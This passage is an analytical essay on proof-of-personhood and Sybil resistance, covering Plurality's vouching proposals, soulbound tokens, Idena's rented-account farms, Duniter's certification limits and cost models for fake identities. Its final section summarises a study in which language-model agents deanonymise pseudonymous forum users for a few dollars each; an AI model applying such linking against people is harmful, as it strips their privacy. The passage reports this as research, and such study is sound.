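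Weyl and Tang add that uniqueness alone is of little use, because most services also need other information, such as a person's citizenship or qualifications. This objection seems weaker than their others, because a forum or an online poll may need only uniqueness, and people can present a second credential when a service needs more.

They would instead identify people by their dealings with others. Someone who has to show that they are over 18 could ask old friends, a school, a doctor or the government to vouch for them. A service with more at stake could ask for more of these sources, and one corrupt source would do limited harm. Someone who lost the key to their account could recover it with help from, say, three of five friends or institutions they had chosen.

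But most services have no direct ties to most of their users. One solution is to rely on large institutions, such as employers and churches. Suppose there were 300 of them and everyone belonged to 100 at random. Two strangers would then have about 100 × 100 / 300 ≈ 33 in common, and almost never fewer than five. Another solution is to follow chains of acquaintance. If everyone has 100 relationships, a person can reach 100² = 10,000 people in two steps and 100⁵ = 10 billion in five, more than everyone alive. Real circles of friends overlap, so most studies find that connecting two people takes about six steps.

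This arithmetic makes it plausible that somebody can vouch for nearly anyone, but it doesn't rule out the same person being vouched for twice. A school can confirm a former pupil's age without knowing that the pupil has already opened another account with their church's help. Weyl and Tang are more open about other difficulties. A huge range of systems would have to work together, most people couldn't manage so many relationships without software, and facts shared between friends could leak into settings where they don't belong.

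### Soulbound tokens and Molly White's objections

Much of this approach goes back to *Decentralized Society*, a paper Weyl published with Puja Ohlhaver and Buterin in May 2022. It proposed "soulbound tokens", which are blockchain records that the holder can't sell or give away. A university could issue one for a degree. On a podcast the following month, Buterin said the tokens could also record things people might prefer to hide. A lender could issue one for a $10,000 debt, so that the borrower couldn't quietly take out a hundred such loans.

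The paper said such a system need only be "acceptably non-dystopian" to be worth pursuing. The software engineer Molly White thought this was a very low bar, and White (2022) asked in a blog post, *Is "acceptably non-dystopian" self-sovereign identity even possible?*

Buterin proposed to protect borrowers' privacy by storing debts on the blockchain in encrypted form and letting borrowers use a ZK proof to show that they had no open loans. He then suggested that people could prove in a similar way that they had no criminal record. White replied that it is useful for criminal record checks to be slow and expensive, because few organizations then bother with them outside cases such as work with children. If the proof is quick and cheap, any club, conference or online game can demand it, and people with convictions will be shut out of far more than they are now. Encryption doesn't prevent this,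 because the harm comes from organizations demanding the proof. This is her best argument, and it applies just as well to anonymous proof of a state ID.

Her objection about consent is easier to answer. Anyone can send a token to an Ethereum account without the owner's consent. If the owner couldn't remove it, a harasser could permanently attach the owner's home address or intimate photos to the account. Verifiable credentials, a rival format, can keep data off the blockchain and require the recipient's agreement. A lender could still require borrowers to accept the record as a condition of the loan, but few people would agree to a record of their crimes.

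White also doubted that ordinary people could protect the keys to all their records, because so many already lose their cryptocurrency. Recovery through friends helps someone who has lost a key, but it can't undo the damage once a thief has copied the records.

She also objected to vouching. BrightID, a social-graph project, revealed who had verified whom and could penalize people for their acquaintances' bad behavior. It still couldn't guarantee one identity per person, because someone could find a separate group of people to verify each new identity.

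### Where Buterin agrees with Plurality, and where he doesn't

Buterin reviewed Weyl and Tang's book in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024). His main lesson from the identity chapter was that any method relying on a single factor is too fragile. He thought combining several factors was fairly easy for account recovery, since each user chooses whom to trust and a bad choice mostly hurts that user. Voting and basic income are harder, because the whole community seems to need to agree on who its members are.

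Circles, a basic-income currency, tries to get around this. Anyone can open as many accounts as they like, and each account creates one coin an hour. But users treat an account's coins as real only if a chain of trust connects them to that account, so a thousand fake accounts that nobody trusts produce worthless coins. This can work for a currency because two people can disagree about which coins are real, whereas an election needs a single count.

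Buterin's other option is to drop the yes-or-no test of personhood and give each account votes or payments in proportion to a score like Human Passport's. Ethereum projects that give away tokens have done something similar. But scoring loses the equality that makes people want one identity per person. A real person with few documents and few connections might get 0.3 of a vote, while someone with a thousand bots scoring 0.01 each would get ten votes.

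Weyl and Tang also want voting systems to discount the votes of people who act alike. As Buterin describes their proposal, *N* closely correlated votes should count as √*N*, so one owner's 10,000 accounts would count as 100 votes. If every account costs the same, an owner who wants the weight of *N* votes has to pay for *N*² accounts, which is the same cost curve as under Buterin's N² rule. It is hard to know which voters are correlated, since an attacker will try to make their accounts look independent. Buterin suggested using the votes themselves as evidence, but he considers the ideal formula an open research problem.

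In his review, Buterin doesn't directly disagree with Weyl and Tang about identity. He does say he wants far more radical technology than they seem to hope for, and that their book has no real notion of better and worse ideas, only of combining more perspectives.

They nevertheless differ on identity in practice. Weyl and Tang consider biometric systems too reductive to support the society they want, whereas Buterin wants such projects to supply the first users of a social graph. They also differ on the purpose of privacy. Weyl and Tang want information to stay within the group that shares it, and they care more about the group's norms than about individual control. Buterin wants pseudonyms that still protect people when an employer or a government demands to see everything. An official can also question the friends and colleagues who are able to vouch for a person.

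## Evidence on the points in dispute

### Do verified people act independently?

A system that gives each person one vote assumes that whoever passes the personhood check also controls the account. This assumption failed within three years on Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019 to give every verified human one vote and one share of the rewards. *Compressed to 0*, by Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, covers the network up to May 2022, when a few operators controlled a large share of its verified accounts.

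Idena used puzzles instead of biometrics. Every one to three weeks, all members had to log in at the same moment and solve six puzzles within two minutes. Each puzzle had pictures, chosen by other members, that formed a story in one order and made no sense in another. Because everyone took the test at once, hardly anyone could pass it for more than one account, and bots failed it in those years.

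Idena also made accounts hard to sell by locking up 20% of an account's earnings as a stake. A seller who still had the private key could withdraw the stake after the sale, which also cancelled the account, so buying one was a bad deal. Instead of buying accounts, operators paid recruits to turn up and solve the puzzles, and kept the keys themselves. Some handed out altered software that hid the key from the person using it. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team about a pool of more than 500 people who solved puzzles for pay or found others to do so.

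The pay did not have to be high. An account earned a median of $14 per session for about 15 minutes of work. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median hourly wage at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia, where two of the three largest operators recruited.

From March 2021, Idena let accounts join together openly in pools. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts, and every one showed signs that somebody other than the members had the keys. For example, many accounts made the same transaction at the same time, or sent all their earnings to one wallet. Some of the pools had financial ties to each other, so the 31 pools amounted to 23 separate entities. Those 23 controlled at least about 40% of all accounts and about 48% of the rewards. Three of them had about 19% of the accounts and 24% of the rewards.

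The transaction records can't show what the recruits understood or agreed to, because informed members who trusted a manager with their keys would have produced the same records. Part of the paper's evidence that most recruits were "puppets" is that nobody advertised a key-keeping service and no members complained that a manager had cheated them. Two operators with about 14% of the accounts did confirm that they paid people. The 40% figure may also be too low, because it leaves out 84 mid-sized pools with another 21.5% of the accounts.

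Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both he and Berman hold its tokens, so they have a financial interest in the network's later design, which according to the paper shifted incentives away from this practice. But the practice is awkward for a founder to report, which makes the finding more believable.

Idena's experience counts against the idea that uniqueness is enough. An iris scan would have caught the rare person with three accounts, but not the operators' recruits, who were all real, distinct people. World ID doesn't make people return every few weeks, so its main problem so far has been one-off sales. Ohlhaver and colleagues think such sales occur until a system can block them, and that renting then follows. Idena fits this pattern, but one network isn't enough to establish a general rule.

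There is less evidence on whether people can rent out attestations in the same way. Proof of Humanity requires an existing member to vouch for each newcomer, and Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a case in which one of its profiles was accused of running sock puppets. The team behind BrightID has seen users sell their accounts because they didn't know what the accounts were. Vouching may even suit a human farm, because recruits who bring in their own friends and relatives can truthfully attest that they know one another, and their part of the social graph will look like any other community.

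BrightID lets people who have sold an account go back to whoever verified them and have it cancelled. Like Idena's stake, this mostly discourages buying accounts, since someone who is renting one out has no reason to cancel it. Unitap, which gives tokens to BrightID users, tries to discourage renting by letting each person choose only a few kinds of token a week. People are meant to use their choices on tokens they want themselves and have none left to rent out. This fails whenever a vote buyer offers more than the other tokens are worth.

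The evidence from Idena supports Weyl and Tang's complaint that proof of uniqueness reveals too little about a person, but it gives much less support to their remedy.

### Can vouching keep fakes out at scale?

Douceur proved that strangers on a network can't keep out fakes without a trusted authority, and that a few accepted accounts can vouch for any number of others. Later researchers got around this by assuming that honest people are well connected to each other by friendships, while fake accounts have few links to honest people. These links, called attack edges, are few because an attacker has to fool somebody to get each one. Prost (2026) reviews their methods, including SybilGuard and SybilRank, in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*.

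SybilRank takes short random walks from friend to friend, starting from some accounts known to be honest. A short walk seldom crosses one of the few attack edges, so little trust reaches the accounts on the other side. The attacker can add another million fakes there, but they all share the same small amount of trust. The limit on accepted fakes therefore depends on how many honest people the attacker has fooled, rather than on how many accounts the attacker has made.

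The method needs those honest starting accounts. Prost cites a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation system that treats all accounts symmetrically can be immune to Sybil attacks. Roughly, an attacker can build a replica of the honest network, and the shape of the graph doesn't show which is the original. Somebody has to choose where the walks start, which brings back a little of the authority that Douceur said was necessary. The assumption about friendships can fail too. Schoenebeck and colleagues showed that attacks at the edge of the network defeat this kind of method, probably because honest newcomers there also have few links.

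A currency called Ğ1 has used vouching to decide who receives a basic income. It runs on Duniter, software for currencies of this kind, and Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, worked out how many fakes its rules would let in. There are three main rules:

- A new member needs certifications from at least 5 existing members.
- Nobody can certify more than 100 others.
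- Each member must be within 5 steps of at least 80% of the "referent" members, those who have given and received enough certifications to count as central.

In the worst case, these rules hardly help. A fake can get four of its five certifications from other recent fakes in its own layer and only one from the previous layer. After certifying later fakes in its own layer, it still has about 96 certifications left for the next. Each layer can therefore be about 96 times as large as the previous one, and the total reaches about 20 billion after five layers.

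That would require every referent member to have certified all of the attackers, which is implausible if people certify only those they know well. Isenmann therefore drew 100,000 random groups of five attackers from the real network of April 2020, which had 2,590 members. With a simple strategy, a typical group could add about 100 fakes, and a few groups could add about 1,500. A hundred is roughly what five people get by using all their certifications (5 × 100, at five per fake), so the distance rule seems to stop most groups after the first layer of fakes.

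This is encouraging, but it isn't an upper bound. Isenmann calls the simple strategy inefficient, and cleverer attackers would presumably do better. The analysis also leaves out Duniter's practice of removing members who no longer meet the distance rule, which attackers could exploit to push honest people out. But it leaves out a five-day wait between certifications too, and with that wait an attacker would need about 16 months to issue all 100. A stricter limit would slow honest growth as well, because five attackers adding 100 fakes look just like five honest people introducing 100 friends.

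We can learn little from a network of 2,590 people about one with tens of millions. *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* calls scaling the largest problem for social-graph projects. It describes Circles as one of the largest in operation, but gives no figures for its membership or the number of fake identities it has let in.

BrightID ran into the laziness Buterin had predicted. Most of its users wanted to be verified so they could use an app, and had no interest in verifying anyone else. BrightID responded with Aura, in which a small group of volunteers called players do the verifying. Managers can give players more power to verify or take it away, and can cut off a whole region of the graph if they suspect an attack. SybilRank then has to analyze only the managers. If 1% of users became Aura participants and 1% of those became managers, a system for 10 billion people would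 have one million managers.

Aura could make the computation manageable, but it is built on the assumption that ordinary people won't do the work of deciding who is real. It gives that power to perhaps one person in a hundred, and BrightID still has to attract users. Aura was in early testing when BrightID set out this plan in 2023, so the plan doesn't show that the approach works at scale.

BrightID also tries to stop people from getting a second identity. Players may ask a newcomer to connect with more of the people they know, to check that nobody has already verified them under another account. The better this works, the closer BrightID comes to one ID per person, even without a scanner or a government behind it. A vouching system leaves room for pseudonyms only if the people vouching tolerate them.

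### Can the Nth identity cost more than the first?

Buterin's N² rule is meant to charge one actor with a thousand identities far more than a thousand people with one each, so the seller has to be able to tell the two cases apart. If one actor returns a thousand times under different names, the seller sees a thousand new customers and charges $1, the price of a first identity, each time.

A seller who charges $3 for a second identity must know that the buyer already has one, which requires an underlying ID that nobody can hold twice. A buyer could use a ZK proof to show that they have bought four identities without revealing which four. But the proof would still have to refer to the unique underlying ID, and anyone who forced the buyer to give up that ID's secret might be able to find all their other identities. An explicit N² fee therefore requires a one-per-person check and carries much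 of the coercion risk that Buterin wants to avoid.

Buterin expects the cost of acquiring many identities to rise without anyone setting a price, because it is difficult to build relationships or collect IDs from different issuers. Two mathematical papers from 2026 give reasons to doubt that this will happen for large attackers.

The first, by Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, considers what happens when one resource can support several identities. Say a phone number costs *K* and can verify *m* accounts, and each account costs another *c* to set up. Getting *g* accounts with a separate number for each costs *g*(*K* + *c*). An attacker who shares the numbers pays only

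*K* · ⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *g* · *c*,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. If a number costs $1, can verify five accounts, and each account costs another $0.10, then 100 accounts cost $110 with separate numbers and $30 with shared ones. In each group of five, the first account costs $1.10 and the other four cost ten cents each. This is the reverse of what Buterin wants, since the later identities are cheaper than the first.

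Maleki and colleagues prove that sharing a resource among identities saves money exactly when some resource, used to its full capacity, costs less per identity than the cheapest resource that supports only one. Using published prices for phone verification, they calculate that assuming one number per account overstates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also examine the anonymity network Tor, which in 2023 raised the number of relays it allows at one internet address from two to eight. In their model, the change made it 8% to 72% cheaper to take over a quarter of the directories for Tor's hidden services, depending on the price of an address relative to that of a relay.

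A defender can limit how many identities share a resource, at no extra cost to an honest person with only one. But even a perfect limit only brings the cost of a thousand identities back up to a thousand times the cost of one.

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) examines how the cost of an attack changes over time. It defines *C*(*s*, *T*) as the least an attacker must spend to have the influence of *s* participants through *T* rounds, such as votes. The cost per participant per round falls toward zero over many rounds if the attacker can divide a resource, reuse it and move it between identities, and if influence adds up with the amount held. Money is such a resource. Someone who puts down $20,000 in deposits for a thousand accounts can use those accounts in one vote or in a hundred.

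The paper proves that the total cost instead grows at least in proportion to *s* × *T* if every participant needs a separate channel in every round and nobody can transfer the channel's output or save it for later. Requiring a live human at each puzzle session comes close to meeting these conditions. At $2 per person per session, a hundred sessions with a thousand people cost $200,000. World ID belongs in this second class only to the extent that people can't resell or share their credentials or hand them to automated agents.

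Even with this stronger guarantee, an attacker's cost grows only linearly with the number of identities. A linear cost stops an attack only if each identity costs more than it brings in. On Idena, operators had to pay recruits again for every session but still made money, because each account earned more than its recruit cost.

Buterin's claim about today's providers depends on how hard it is to collect several *different* kinds of ID, which neither paper measures. But an organization can hire another person for about what it paid the last one. This seriously weakens the argument, since the rule exists to stop large actors.

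Idena is the one case in which a system penalized concentration. Once its pools were in the open, each pool got a single vote, however many accounts it contained. By May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts held about 61% of all accounts but 2.4% of the votes. Accounts outside any pool were 27% of the total and had 89% of the votes. No one had to work out who controlled what, because operators had declared their accounts as a group to avoid running a separate network node for each one, which mattered more to them than votes. In an election that people badly wanted to win, operators would have a strong reason to keep their accounts separate.

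### Do several pseudonyms still protect anyone?

Buterin's argument for cheap extra identities assumes that people can keep them separate. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can link them. The researchers, most at ETH Zurich and one at Anthropic, started with 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each person's posts. The agent correctly named 226 of the users (67%) and got 25 wrong. It cost $1 to $4 per person.

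The larger tests used a four-step process. A language model extracts personal details from someone's posts, a search finds the most similar profiles, a model picks the best match, and a last step estimates how likely that match is to be correct. The process was given 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the same people. When tuned so that 99% of its guesses were correct, it found the right account for 45% of the profiles. An older method that compares lists of attributes found 0.1%.

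In another experiment, closer to Buterin's concern, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments into an earlier and a later part, a year apart, as if the person had abandoned one account and opened another. When the process had to match 5,000 people against 10,000 candidates, it linked a third of the people, and 99% of its guesses were again correct.

These rates are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues warn that users who publicly link their accounts may reveal more than others do, and that two halves of one account resemble each other more than a public account and a secret one would. They also tested the agent on real interview transcripts that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. It appeared to identify nine of 33 scientists, although the researchers had to judge the matches by hand. However, the study used models from around the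 end of 2025, and newer ones can probably do better.

People who write more are much easier to link across accounts. One test matched Reddit users only by the films they discussed. With 90% of its guesses correct, the process found 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. This gives some support to Buterin's wish for spare identities, because several accounts with short histories should be harder to link than one with a long history.

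Disguising one's writing style may help less. In a 2025 post, Buterin says he has published anonymously by writing in another language and having a language model on his own computer translate the text into English. This can change someone's vocabulary and rhythm, but it keeps their interests and arguments, and the process Lermen and colleagues built relies mainly on what people say rather than how they say it.

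These results fit Buterin's call for a "large safety buffer". If an attacker can identify someone for a few dollars, a system that allows only one account leaves no way to recover from a mistake.

But the Reddit experiment shows that a new account protects its owner only if they also change what they write about. Someone who keeps discussing the same rare illness or small town will probably be found again, however many identities they can get.

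These tools weaken the coercion argument more. Buterin says an official who demands "all your IDs" can't know whether the list is complete, but the official can use these tools to list a person's probable accounts for a few dollars, without asking. The person can still deny that a probable match is theirs. Denial is much harder once an official has the secret value behind a one-per-person ID, because the official can then compute every account exactly.
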